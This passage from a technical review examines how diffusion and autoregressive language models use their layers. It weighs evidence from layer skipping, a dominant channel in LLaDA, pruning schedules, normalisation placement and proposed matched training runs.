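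The comparison on MBPP, another set of Python tasks, is more convincing because Qwen started ahead there, at 63% to LLaDA's 56%. Qwen fell to 39% with two layers skipped and 12% with six, while LLaDA still scored 52% with six skipped. Dream also scored well on GSM8K with all its layers before collapsing, so a faulty baseline can't explain the whole difference between LLaDA and the other models.

The difference in layer count also cannot explain why LLaDA tolerates skipped layers better than Qwen. Six layers are 18.75% of LLaDA's 32 but 21.4% of Qwen's 28. Skipping five of Qwen's layers (17.9%) comes closest to LLaDA's share, but Qwen then scored only 21% on MBPP. LLaDA scored 50% with seven layers skipped (21.9%).

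The rule for choosing layers is a bigger concern because a high cosine may not identify the least useful layers equally well in every model. If the rule works in LLaDA but picks important layers in Qwen, Qwen will look brittle even if skipping other layers would do little harm. The published breakdown of the selected layers covers only LLaDA. A fairer test would measure the damage from skipping each layer in each model, then remove the layers whose removal does the least damage.

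Qwen may also be unusually fragile for an autoregressive model. In Gromov and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 models could lose more than twice as large a share of their layers as Qwen models before collapsing, so LLaDA might stand out less when compared with a Llama model. LLaDA is also the only diffusion model in the comparison that didn't start from autoregressive weights.

### Does it matter which layers go?

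Goel and colleagues compared their rule with three alternatives on LLaDA. The table shows the percentage of full-depth accuracy that LLaDA kept.

| Layers skipped | How they chose the layers | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Highest cosines, no neighbours | 94 | 83 |
| 6 | Highest cosines, neighbours allowed | 95 | 70 |
| 6 | Evenly spaced | 87 | 55 |
| 6 | Random | 77 | 36 |
| 8 | Highest cosines, no neighbours | 94 | 60 |
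| 8 | Highest cosines, neighbours allowed | 40 | 8 |
| 8 | Evenly spaced | 71 | 30 |
| 8 | Random | 62 | 21 |

They describe skipping consecutive layers as catastrophic. That fits the results when eight layers were skipped, but when six were skipped, allowing them to be adjacent made no difference on GSM8K and a moderate difference on HumanEval.

LLaDA also kept 87% of its GSM8K accuracy without six evenly spaced layers, so some of its tolerance isn't specific to the early layers. The advantage over random removal may come partly from keeping one or two essential layers. A random six of 32 layers includes the first layer 19% of the time. If removing the first layer always reduced accuracy to zero and every other choice did no harm, average retention would be 81%, close to the 77% on GSM8K. This wouldn't fully explain the 36% on HumanEval. A better baseline would remove random layers from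 the early part of the stack but always keep the first few.

Skipping six of LLaDA's 32 layers removes 18.75% of its computation, but the model ran only 4% faster on GSM8K and 10% faster on MATH-500. With two layers skipped, it was 8% slower on GSM8K. The gains from skipping six layers were larger on the code tasks, at 21% for HumanEval and 25% for MBPP. The MBPP gain is more than the removed computation can explain, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the length of the answers or the number of denoising steps. Goel and colleagues present layer skipping as a way to study redundancy, not as a deployment method, so the small savings don't weaken their main claim.

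Changing how LLaDA generates text weakens that claim. In the main experiments, the model reused stored attention states for the text before the section it was generating. With a "dual cache", which also reuses states for the blanks after that section, skipping six layers reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78% to 53%. The full-depth model lost almost no accuracy with this cache. Recomputing the states at every step may normally help LLaDA correct errors caused by the missing layers, while reused states may carry those errors forward. Whether the six layers are close to redundant on GSM8K therefore depends on the generation method.

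### One channel accounts for much of the similarity

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found out why LLaDA's early states look so alike. They ran LLaDA and Llama-3.1-8B on 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long. For LLaDA, they made four copies of each passage and masked a random share of the tokens, though leaving out the masks hardly changed the results. They computed the cosine similarity between the states at every pair of layers, including distant ones.

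In LLaDA, some ranges of more than 15 early layers were almost identical. A single channel, 3848, had a very large value at every token position through roughly the first half of the stack, up to five times as large as the next largest outlier. In Llama, the channel with the largest value changed at almost every layer.

A large shared channel pushes the cosine similarity toward 1 regardless of the other channels' values. When Conzelmann and colleagues set channel 3848 to zero in the similarity calculation, the similarity between LLaDA's layers dropped considerably. The layers were still more similar to each other than Llama's, especially the early ones, so the channel accounts for much of the similarity but not all. The same correction barely changed Llama's profile.

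This also affects how to interpret the earlier plateau. Goel and colleagues chose the cosine because it ignores changes in the whole state's length, and they checked that this length stays fairly stable through the first 60–70% of layers. Neither precaution removes the influence of one dominant channel. Their skipping results still stand because they measured accuracy directly. But the ranking of LLaDA's early layers may depend on very small differences between cosines, and recomputing it without channel 3848 could change which layers the rule selects.

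Removing the channel from the model itself had a much larger effect. On a small subset of GSM8K, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 83% to 0%, and it answered a question about buying glasses by repeating the word *buy*. Removing Llama's largest channel reduced its accuracy by only four points, to 79%.

In their abstract, Conzelmann and colleagues call the channel an "indispensable carrier of information". Elsewhere they compare it to a constant bias, which would hold no information about the text. The collapse fits either description, because removing even a constant this large changes every later normalisation. Mean ablation, which replaces the channel with its average value, would distinguish the two. If accuracy recovered, LLaDA would need the channel's size rather than any information in it.

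### Are the early layers overtrained?

Researchers often attribute the similarity of late layers in autoregressive pre-norm models to undertraining, meaning that those layers never learned to do much. Conzelmann and colleagues argue, based on evidence from the weights, that LLaDA's early layers have the opposite problem.

For a weight matrix $W$, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are the squares of the factors by which $W$ stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. If a few of these values are far larger than the rest, the distribution has a *heavy tail*. The researchers measured this with the Hill estimator. With the eigenvalues in decreasing order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, it is

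$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_i / \lambda_{k+1})},$$

where $k$ is the number of large eigenvalues included. Suppose $k = 3$. If the three largest eigenvalues are 8, 4 and 2 times the fourth, $\alpha$ is 1.72. If they are only 2, 1.5 and 1.2 times the fourth, it is 3.34. A lower $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

The interpretation relies on heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory that associates heavier tails with stronger learning. Under this theory, a layer with a much lower $\alpha$ than the others is overtrained and one with a much higher $\alpha$ is undertrained. LLaDA's early layers had very low values, while Llama's values varied much less with depth. Conzelmann and colleagues conclude that training concentrated LLaDA's early layers on one dominant direction, which made the rest of their representations redundant.

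Overtraining here describes early layers relative to later ones in the same model, and the conference abstract of *Layer Collapse* calls this "relative overtraining". It can't simply mean too much data, because LLaDA was trained on less than a sixth as much text as LLaMA3 8B.

The weight spectrum also can't show that further training harmed these layers. A few strong directions could produce both the low $\alpha$ and the large channel while doing something useful, such as setting the scale of the stream. The two don't always occur together, since the matched 160-million-parameter diffusion model also had low $\alpha$ in its early layers but no such channel. Checkpoints saved during LLaDA's training would test the overtraining account more directly. It would be more plausible if early layers first became useful and then grew more alike as performance stopped improving. Nie and colleagues ran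 the 8B training only once, so another run might produce a different channel or none.

Absolute differences in $\alpha$ between LLaDA and Llama are hard to interpret because the shape of a matrix can affect its eigenvalues. Conzelmann and colleagues describe the two architectures as nearly identical, but LLaDA has larger attention matrices and a narrower feed-forward step. Comparing LLaDA's early layers with its late layers avoids this problem.

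### Pruning weights is not the same as removing layers

Conzelmann and colleagues then tested whether LLaDA's early layers can lose more of their weights. They used WANDA, a pruning method that sets individual weights to zero after taking into account both the size of each weight and the size of its inputs. *Sparsity* is the share of weights it removes. For a stack of $T$ layers with average sparsity $s$, the schedule that prunes early layers more heavily gives layer $t$ a sparsity of

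$$s + 0.08\left(1 - \frac{2(t-1)}{T-1}\right).$$

At an average of 50%, the first layer loses 58% of its weights and the last loses 42%. The opposite schedule reverses these shares.

At 50% average sparsity, pruning the early layers more heavily improved LLaDA's performance by 8.4% and reduced Llama's by 8.4%. Across the tests, the best option was usually uniform pruning or heavier pruning of early layers for LLaDA, and uniform pruning or heavier pruning of late layers for Llama.

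The one clear exception was at 70% sparsity on question-answering tasks, where LLaDA did much better when the late layers lost more weights. Conzelmann and colleagues suspect that such heavy pruning starts to remove weights connected to channel 3848. At lower sparsity, WANDA protects those weights because their inputs are so large. If they are right, the early layers have many dispensable weights and a few that the model needs.

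LLaDA also tolerated compression better overall. At 50% sparsity, it was almost twice as accurate as Llama on GSM8K, despite being less accurate before pruning. Storing each weight in three bits reduced LLaDA's GSM8K score by 1.8% and Llama's by 64.7%.

The reversal in the pruning schedules is evidence about depth because the total number of removed weights stayed the same. The three-bit storage results don't provide such evidence, since the researchers compressed every layer equally. Even the pruning results don't establish that LLaDA can lose a whole early layer. A layer that keeps 42% of its weights still runs, and it may still make the few changes that later layers need.

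### The first layers seem to be essential

*Empirical Analysis of Layer Redundancy in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that early layers are redundant, since it found LLaDA's initial layers consistently critical. A small trained *router* before each layer controls whether that layer runs for the whole sequence, based on a summary of the states at masked positions. Across six benchmarks, routing gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than fixed or random skipping. On PIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday physical tasks, it saved 14.26% of the computation, equivalent to skipping between four and five layers per pass, with no loss of accuracy.

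A router's decisions are weaker evidence than the results of removing layers directly, because they depend on how the router was trained. The first router's input is also a summary of the blanks, which can't reveal much about the text because every blank holds the same mask-token vector before any layer has run. That could explain why its decision is always the same, but not why the decision is always to run the layer.

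Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They removed layers from LLaDA and tested it on ten GSM8K problems. The full model solved seven of them.

| What they removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| One layer, averaged over all positions | 60.9 |
| Two consecutive layers, averaged | 48.8 |
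| Four consecutive layers, averaged | 28.8 |
| Layers 1–4 | 0 |
| Layers 15–18 | 30 |
| Layers 29–32 | 10 |

Removing a single layer usually did limited damage. Over 32 such removals and ten problems, the altered models gave 195 correct answers where the full model would have given 224, an average loss of about 9 percentage points. Removing two consecutive layers lowered accuracy by 21 points on average, and removing four lowered it by 41, only slightly more than two and four times the loss for one. Most layers therefore seem to contribute modestly, and their contributions roughly add up. With ten problems, each answer is worth ten points, so the result for any particular group of layers is very uncertain.

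Zhong and colleagues also removed the attention and feed-forward steps separately. Removing the first layer's attention step did disproportionate damage, an exception to the general pattern. They suggest that this step first mixes the context into each token's state, and most layers then make incremental corrections. The similarity measurements fit this account, since the state changed much more across the first layer than across later ones.

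Autoregressive models also need their first layer. Lad and colleagues found that deleting it was catastrophic in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Dr.LLM* (2025) trained routers to skip, run once or repeat each layer in two autoregressive Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Early layers almost always ran once, middle layers were the most likely to be skipped, and late layers often ran more than once, especially on harder reasoning problems. LLaDA therefore probably differs from autoregressive models in what happens soon after the first layers.

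### Does redundancy change during generation?

The router study also found that more of LLaDA's layers become redundant as denoising proceeds. Later steps have fewer blanks and more context, so the remaining predictions may need less computation. Late errors also have fewer steps left in which to spread, which may explain part of the trend.

Goel and colleagues found almost no change in the cosine profile between steps, and Conzelmann and colleagues found that the largest channels in the early and middle layers barely changed either. If the router study is right, these cosines don't capture a change in how much LLaDA depends on each layer. By contrast, *Shallow-π* (2026) reports that in a robot-control model that generates actions by denoising, layer similarity varied substantially with the step, which makes any fixed skipping rule based on similarity unreliable.

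LLaDA may also repeat work from one step to the next. Zhong and colleagues found that its final states at consecutive steps had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.96–0.99. Normally, the model discards those states and starts the next step from the tokens alone. The researchers added an attention step to the first layer that could read the previous step's final states. Training only the new parts raised GSM8K accuracy from 78.6% to 80.1%, and also training small adapters in the rest of the model raised it to 83.5%. Part of the larger gain may come from fine-tuning on worked reasoning problems. Still, the gains suggest that the discarded states contain something useful that the early layers don't fully rebuild at each step.

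### Which of these results can hold together?

The skipping and router results are compatible if LLaDA needs its first layer, or first few layers, but can do without many of the early layers that follow. Goel and colleagues' rule would normally keep the first layer because the state changes so much there, so their claim about early layers is based mainly on tests of the layers after it. Zhong and colleagues removed layers 1 to 4 together, so the loss of layer 1 alone could explain the collapse to 0%.

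Each of layers 3 to 12 could be useful even if the model can do without any one of them. Suppose each adds a similar small correction. Skipping every second layer leaves five corrections, which may be enough for most maths problems, while skipping eight in a row leaves only two. This would fit the difference between skipping scattered and neighbouring layers in Goel and colleagues' eight-layer test. The 53% score with the dual cache suggests that the margin is small, even for scattered layers.

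The results for layers 15 to 18 are harder to explain. Removing them lowered the score of Zhong and colleagues' version of LLaDA by 40 points, but Goel and colleagues skipped six high-cosine layers, which were allowed to be adjacent, and lost almost nothing on GSM8K. Their six layers may have come from earlier in the stack, or the ten-problem sample may be misleading. Removing each group of four neighbouring layers in turn and running the full GSM8K test would settle this, particularly if layer 1 were tested separately from layers 2 to 5.

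Running the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B would give a better comparison with LLaDA than Qwen does, since Llama and LLaDA both have 32 layers. The experiment could also record the propagated effect at masked positions. Goel et al. and Zhong et al. measured task accuracy after skipping layers, so it is unclear whether LLaDA's later layers make no use of the removable early ones or compensate when they are missing.

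## Can a difference in depth use be attributed to the training objective?

On current evidence, a difference in depth use can be attributed only partly to the training objective. In the best-controlled comparison, a diffusion model's early layers were more similar to one another than those of its autoregressive counterpart, but the two models also used different attention. Other design choices, such as where a model normalises its residual stream, can reverse a depth profile while the objective stays the same.

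### What changes along with the objective

LLaDA and Qwen2.5-7B differ in training data, number of layers, tokens seen and later fine-tuning, as well as in training objective. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's redundant layers to its objective "rather than architecture alone". Comparing two unrelated models can't support that conclusion, because any of the other differences could have produced the same result.

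Moving from autoregressive to masked diffusion training also changes several things at once. It usually means switching to two-way attention and putting mask tokens in the input, and it reduces the share of tokens the model learns from in each pass. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, point out that an autoregressive model learns from almost every token in a sequence, a masked diffusion model from half of them on average, and a traditional masked model from 15–25%. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) describes another change, from predicting the next token to predicting the token at the same position.

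The table lists five kinds of comparison, roughly from the least to the most informative about the objective.

| Design | Example | What it helps rule out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | LLaDA and Qwen2.5-7B | Very little | Almost everything |
| Sizes within a family | ESM2, 8M to 15B | A pattern that exists at only one scale | The objective never changes, so it goes untested |
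| Near-twins | LLaDA and Llama 3.1 8B | Number of layers, most of the layer design | Data, tokens seen, attention, fine-tuning |
| Converted models | Qwen2.5-7B and Dream | Architecture, initial weights | Attention, extra training and its data |
| Matched pairs trained from scratch | Two 160M models | Data, size, normalisation, training length | Attention, blanks, loss weighting |

Llama 3.1 and LLaDA are very similar, but Llama 3.1 lets groups of attention heads share some of their computation and LLaDA does not. Muhtar and colleagues found that this kind of sharing was associated with slower growth of the residual stream and more effective layers in autoregressive models. If the same holds for diffusion models, the lack of sharing would mostly weaken LLaDA's late layers, so it probably doesn't explain the redundancy near the input. But it is one more reason not to attribute the whole difference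 between the two models to the training objective.

### Normalisation alone can reverse a profile

Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, trained two LLaMA-style autoregressive models with 130 million parameters on 2.2 billion tokens. The models differed only in normalisation, but their depth profiles were nearly mirror images.

In the post-norm model, the first three layers were especially similar to their neighbours. Removing any one of layers 0 to 7 did little harm to performance on a set of easy science questions, while layers 9 to 11 were critical. In the pre-norm model, the late layers were the most similar, and removing almost any layer after the first made little difference. The models predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 26.95 and 26.78, so overall quality is unlikely to explain these differences.

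Li and colleagues found the same contrast between two published models. In BERT-large, which is post-norm, the early layers were the easiest to remove, and removing layer 2 or 3 slightly raised accuracy on a reading test. In LLaMA2-7B, which is pre-norm, the late layers were the easiest to remove. They acknowledge that the models also differ in training data, activation functions and context length. They do not mention that the models also differ in training objective and direction of attention.

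The small matched pair shows that post-norm can produce weak early layers like BERT's in an autoregressive model. Comparing the original BERT with GPT-style models therefore can't separate the effect of masked training on those layers from the effect of normalisation. The choice of test also matters, since earlier studies found that BERT-style models kept most of their performance without their final layers.

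Normalisation doesn't explain LLaDA, however. LLaDA is pre-norm, like Llama, and still has its most similar layers near the input.

### Why might pre-norm weaken the late layers?

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the growth of the residual stream. Consider how a small change in a sublayer's input $x$ affects its output $y$. In a pre-norm model,

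$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \approx I + \frac{1}{\sigma} J_f,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries and $J_f$ is the derivative of the sublayer itself. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the additive path, which passes every change straight through. The $1/\sigma$ comes from normalisation, which divides the stream by its own size before the sublayer reads it.

Suppose the states for *ferry* and *ferries* differ by 1 in some channel. If $\sigma = 1$, the sublayer receives a difference of 1. If the stream has grown to $\sigma = 10$, it receives a difference of 0.1 and responds about a tenth as strongly, while the additive path still carries the full difference of 1. A late layer therefore comes closer to copying its input. Sun and colleagues measured the derivatives of layers in LLaMA2-7B and found that they were increasingly close to the identity in deeper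 layers.

A post-norm model has the opposite problem. The derivative is approximately $(I + J_f)/\sigma$, so normalisation also shrinks the signal on the additive path. A 12-layer model normalises 24 times. If $\sigma$ is 1.2 each time, the training signal travelling back along this path is about 80 times weaker when it reaches the first layer, so the early layers may learn very little.

The mathematical argument is weaker than the basic idea. Sun and colleagues say in their abstract that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, but their lemma only bounds the growth between linear and exponential. The lemma's growth rule multiplies the variance by about $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Starting from a variance of 1, with every constant set to 1, this gives 2, 3.4, 5.3 and about 250 at layer 32. This growth is roughly quadratic, whereas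 exponential growth would give about 29 trillion at the same layer.

Their argument that very deep layers become almost pure copies assumes exponential growth. Under quadratic growth, each layer still has less influence than the one before, but the decline is gradual. The rule therefore predicts that late layers are weak but not useless, which agrees with their description of these layers as contributing less "but not nothing".

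If the growing stream is the cause, slowing its growth should make late layers more useful. Sun and colleagues tested this with *LayerNorm Scaling*, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. It reduced the variance of the late layers and the training loss in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Later results are less favourable. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) applied the same scaling to autoregressive models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The scaled models relied less on late layers than the ordinary ones. They had lower depth scores, and their decoded predictions came close to the final answer at earlier layers. Perhaps the method keeps the residual stream small partly by shrinking what the late layers add to it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling got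 worse beyond 96 layers, even when each method used its best learning rate.

Post-norm doesn't always fail in deep models either. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) replaced the additive path with a different kind of connection and trained post-norm models with more than 1,000 layers. The placement of normalisation can clearly change a model's depth profile, but the growing stream is probably not the full explanation.

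### One objective can produce several profiles

The training schedule can also change how a model uses its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared ordinary autoregressive training with *depth growing*, which starts with a shallow model and repeatedly inserts copies of its middle layers during training. Each step added four layers. The finished grown models had the same architecture, training text and next-token objective as the ordinary ones.

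At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model and the two grown versions had almost the same loss on unseen text (1.96, 1.97 and 1.96), but their depth profiles differed considerably. On a simple reasoning task that required tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more. Models trained on the same objective to almost the same loss can therefore have different depth profiles.

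Muhtar and colleagues identified further influences on depth use in autoregressive models. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, was associated with a smaller residual stream and more effective layers. So were longer training sequences, shared attention computation and mixtures of experts. They classify all of these as forms of sparsity because each reduces the number of weights, tokens or independent components that contribute strongly to an update.

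Two models trained with different objectives often also differ in several of these settings. Developers choose some settings, such as the learning rate, to suit the objective, so even in a careful comparison, researchers may have to choose between using the same value for both models and using the best value for each.

### The closest matched pair

In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann and colleagues avoid most of these problems by training two models themselves. Both use the 160-million-parameter Pythia architecture and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text in the same order, with the same batch size, sequence length, weight decay and learning-rate schedule.

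The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the states at different layers, then averaged it within the first four layers and within the last four.

| Model | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Autoregressive | 0.818 | 0.829 |

The diffusion model's early layers are clearly more alike than its late ones, and also more alike than the autoregressive model's early layers. This matches the direction of the difference between LLaDA and Llama. However, layer similarity barely changes with depth in the autoregressive model, so the two models don't show clearly opposite trends.

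The averages also understate the differences. Each one covers 16 comparisons among four layers, so it must include each layer's comparison with itself, which always gives 1. Without those self-comparisons, the averages would be 0.836 and 0.716 for the diffusion model, and 0.757 and 0.772 for the autoregressive one.

Pruning gave a similar result. The diffusion model did best when its early layers lost more weights than its late ones. The autoregressive model did best with the opposite schedule, though the schedule made little difference to it at sparsities up to about 40%. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on cosines. However, Conzelmann and colleagues picked the best of several trained models at each sparsity level, which could favour one schedule by chance.

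The paper reports one training run per model at each of three learning rates, with no repeats using different random seeds. The three runs therefore can't show how much similarity varies by chance at a fixed learning rate. The gap of 0.06 between the early layers may be far larger than this variation, but only repeated runs could establish that.

The main text describes the two models as differing only in the training objective, but the appendix lists four changes for the diffusion model:

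- two-way attention instead of causal attention
- random masking of the input
- a weighted loss computed only at the masked positions
- a mask token, which takes over an unused place in the vocabulary.

The experiment is good evidence about the combination of changes, including two-way attention, that most developers call diffusion training, but it does not show which change matters. Two-way attention alone might make the early layers more alike, even in a model trained to predict the next token.

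Two models trained on the same number of tokens may also have learned different amounts. Xue and colleagues compared left-to-right and any-order training in identical causal models and found that the any-order model learned much more slowly at first. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an autoregressive model converged faster but began overfitting earlier than a diffusion model trained on the same data. If layer use changes during training, two models can differ just because one is further along. Measuring layer use in both models at several checkpoints would test this.

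### What changes when researchers convert a model?

A diffusion model converted from an autoregressive model has the same architecture and starts with that model's weights. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such pairs. Dream was converted from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B.

They gave each model pairs of inputs that differed only in the information that determines the answer. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads and feed-forward steps contributed to the change in output. They then kept the 1,000 connections with the largest contributions and computed a *centre of gravity*. Like the depth score, this is an average layer number, here weighted by the total contribution assigned to each layer. A lower value means the most important connections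 are closer to the input. The table gives the value before and after conversion.

| Task | Qwen2.5 to Dream | LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Work out which person receives something | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Name a year later than a given one | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

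For the last two tasks, where a good answer depends on the whole sequence, the centre moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier. In the first task, where the earlier text is enough, it moved slightly later. The second task can also be solved from the earlier text, but its centre moved 4 to 6 layers earlier, so the direction of the shift does not fully separate the two kinds of task.

The large shifts are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts, because they remained when the researchers resampled the examples. They also remained when the researchers kept as few as 50 connections. Removing the early structures identified in Dream and DiffuLLaMA harmed performance on the number task more than removing random or late ones, so these early layers seem to matter.

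This result is compatible with the finding that Dream's layer similarities closely follow Qwen's, because a small change to a state can carry the information that decides an answer. Conversion may change which small updates the model relies on while leaving the overall directions of the states almost unchanged, so a researcher who measured only cosines would not detect the difference.

Kong and colleagues don't attribute the shift to the diffusion loss alone. Converting a model to diffusion also changes its attention, training data, form of input and course of training. For the diffusion models, they combined measurements from several denoising steps, in which the input contains blanks. Early layers may become more important simply because they have to bring context to those blanks.

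The analysis also covered only problems that both models in a pair solved. For the number task, that was about 20% of the problems, though Dream solved 48% and Qwen 24%. The figures therefore leave out every problem that only Dream solved, where new computation seems most likely.

To separate some of these causes, a researcher could continue training Qwen on Dream's data with the next-token objective for the same number of steps. If a shift also appeared in this model, diffusion training would not be needed to explain it. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) describes two models converted from the same weights, one that keeps causal attention within the prompt and one that uses two-way attention everywhere. Comparing their depth use would isolate the effect of attention within the prompt.

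### Changing the loss and little else

A few experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the loss. In one, Csordás and colleagues left question tokens out of the loss and found that small autoregressive transformers then used more layers for the answers, at least on the four examples they checked.

They also tested MoEUT, a transformer that reuses the same layer weights at different depths. It used more of its depth even when it had to learn the questions, and even more when it didn't. Changing the architecture can therefore have a similar effect to changing the loss, and the two effects can add up.

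Alajrami and Aletras changed what BERT models had to predict while keeping two-way attention, and probes found some information at different layers depending on the prediction target. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the target affects how text models use their depth, but neither compares next-token prediction with diffusion.

The most systematic test comes from image generation. An image diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures by predicting the clean image, the noise, or a mixture of the two. In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with the same architecture on these targets and adjusted the loss so that changing the target would not change the weight given to each noise level.

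Meng and colleagues obtained a depth profile by using each layer's states to match corresponding points in two photographs, such as the left ears of two cats. Accuracy usually stayed low for the first few layers, then rose to a peak and fell again. It stayed low for more layers in models that predicted a mixture of image and noise than in models that predicted mostly one of them. They suggest that these early layers extract and store the information needed for the final prediction, and that there is more to extract and store when the target is a mixture.

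An intervention supports part of this explanation. Removing the feed-forward updates from the early layers improved matching accuracy but raised the model's prediction error from 0.385 to 0.418, so those updates helped prediction in a way the matching test could not detect.

Changing the loss weighting also changed the profile. A model with a mostly clean-image target had a shorter initial stretch when training emphasised less noisy images. When the target was pure noise and training emphasised very noisy images, the peak largely disappeared. A very noisy input is already close to that target, so a detailed representation of the image would do little to improve the prediction.

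This is good evidence that a training target can shape a profile when attention and architecture stay fixed. This finding doesn't transfer directly to text, because masked diffusion models always predict the original token, never noise. The result about weighting may be more relevant, since training text models with the $1/t$ weight emphasises different masking rates than training without it, and could produce different profiles. The initial stretch also became shorter as the image models trained, which is another reason to compare models at more than one checkpoint.

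### Separating the loss, the masking rate and attention

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces Ettin, five matched pairs of models ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. One model in each pair uses causal attention and next-token prediction, while the other uses two-way attention and masked prediction. The two otherwise share the same training data, architecture and recipe. Measuring these pairs layer by layer would be a much cleaner test than comparing BERT with GPT, but no such measurements seem to have been published.

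The Ettin suite also includes models trained on one objective and then the other, in both orders. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) includes models trained first on next-token prediction and then on masked prediction. Profiling these models would show whether the first objective has a lasting effect on depth use, as it seems to have had in Dream. But as long as the objective and the attention change together, comparing more such pairs cannot separate their effects.

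That requires models with unusual combinations of the two. Xue and colleagues show that one such combination is practical. Since masked diffusion amounts to predicting tokens one at a time in random order, a causal transformer can learn the task if it receives the tokens in shuffled order, along with the position of the next token to predict. For the ferry sentence, it might receive *noon*, then *ferry*, and then have to predict the fifth word. *WeDLM* (2025) likewise recovers masked tokens with causal attention, by letting every blank attend to all the visible words.

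Conversely, a model can use two-way attention within *The ferry to Dover* and predict only the word that follows. It can't copy that word because the word isn't in its input.

Six training runs could then separate the main factors:

| Run | Training task | Attention | Share of tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Next token, left to right | Causal | Not applicable |
| 2 | Next token, left to right | Two-way within the visible text | Not applicable |
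| 3 | Next token, in random order | Causal in the shuffled order | Not applicable |
| 4 | Masked diffusion | Two-way | Any rate from 0 to 1 |
| 5 | Masked prediction | Two-way | Always 50% |
| 6 | Masked prediction | Two-way | Always 15% |

Runs 1 and 2 differ in attention, and runs 1 and 3 differ in the order of prediction. Runs 3 and 4 have equivalent losses but different attention, although run 4 also needs blanks. Runs 4 and 5 hide the same share of tokens on average, so comparing them tests whether using a range of masking rates matters. Comparing runs 5 and 6 tests the effect of the rate. An extra version of run 4 that weights every masked token equally would test the effect of the $1/t$ weighting.

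All the models should be pre-norm, have the same number of layers, and see the same text in the same order. Run 2 makes only one prediction per pass, so it should also be compared with a version of run 1 that counts the loss at just one position per sequence. With five random seeds for each of the six main runs, the experiment would need 30 models, which is realistic at 160 million parameters each.

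The measurements also have to match across models. Researchers could skip each layer at the same random positions in every model, then record how later layers change at the other positions and how much each model's own loss increases. They would also repeat any cosine measurements without the largest channels. Repeating all of these measurements at several checkpoints would separate lasting differences from differences in learning speed.

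If early layers were weak in runs 2, 4, 5 and 6 but not in runs 1 and 3, two-way attention would be the likely cause. If they were weak in runs 3 and 4 but not in runs 1 and 2, learning to predict tokens in any order would be the more likely cause. Weak early layers in run 4 alone would point to a combination of two-way attention and varied masking rates.

The experiment could not explain why LLaDA depends on a single dominant channel, because its 160-million-parameter diffusion model did not develop one. Conzelmann and colleagues expect such channels to appear only in much larger models. They suggest testing this by training diffusion models with 350 million to 16 billion parameters, but lacked the computing resources to do so.

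## What does a depth profile say about what a model can do?

A depth profile alone is weak evidence of what a model can do. Removing a layer may leave a model's score on one test unchanged but lower its score on another, or on the same questions in a different format. The profile also describes a single pass through the layers, while most written answers take many passes.

### The same questions in two formats

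MMLU questions have four answer options, and researchers can score a model's answers in two ways. In *likelihood scoring*, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, without having it write a reply. In *generation*, the model writes a reply and they extract its choice.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and measured MMLU accuracy using both likelihood scoring and generation. Under likelihood scoring, accuracy fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers. Under generation, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. Likelihood scoring alone would have made most of the layers seem redundant.

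Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and coherence over long text need all of a model's layers, but two simpler effects could contribute to this result. Under likelihood scoring, a model that has lost all relevant ability still scores about 25% by guessing, while under generation it can score zero if its replies contain no recognisable answer. Small errors also accumulate over a long reply. If a model needs 200 correct tokens and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds in 82% of its attempts. If removing a layer lowers that rate to 99%, it succeeds in only 13%, although its accuracy on a one-token answer falls by less than one percentage point. Generation could therefore be more sensitive to the removal of any layer, even if no layer specialises in reasoning.

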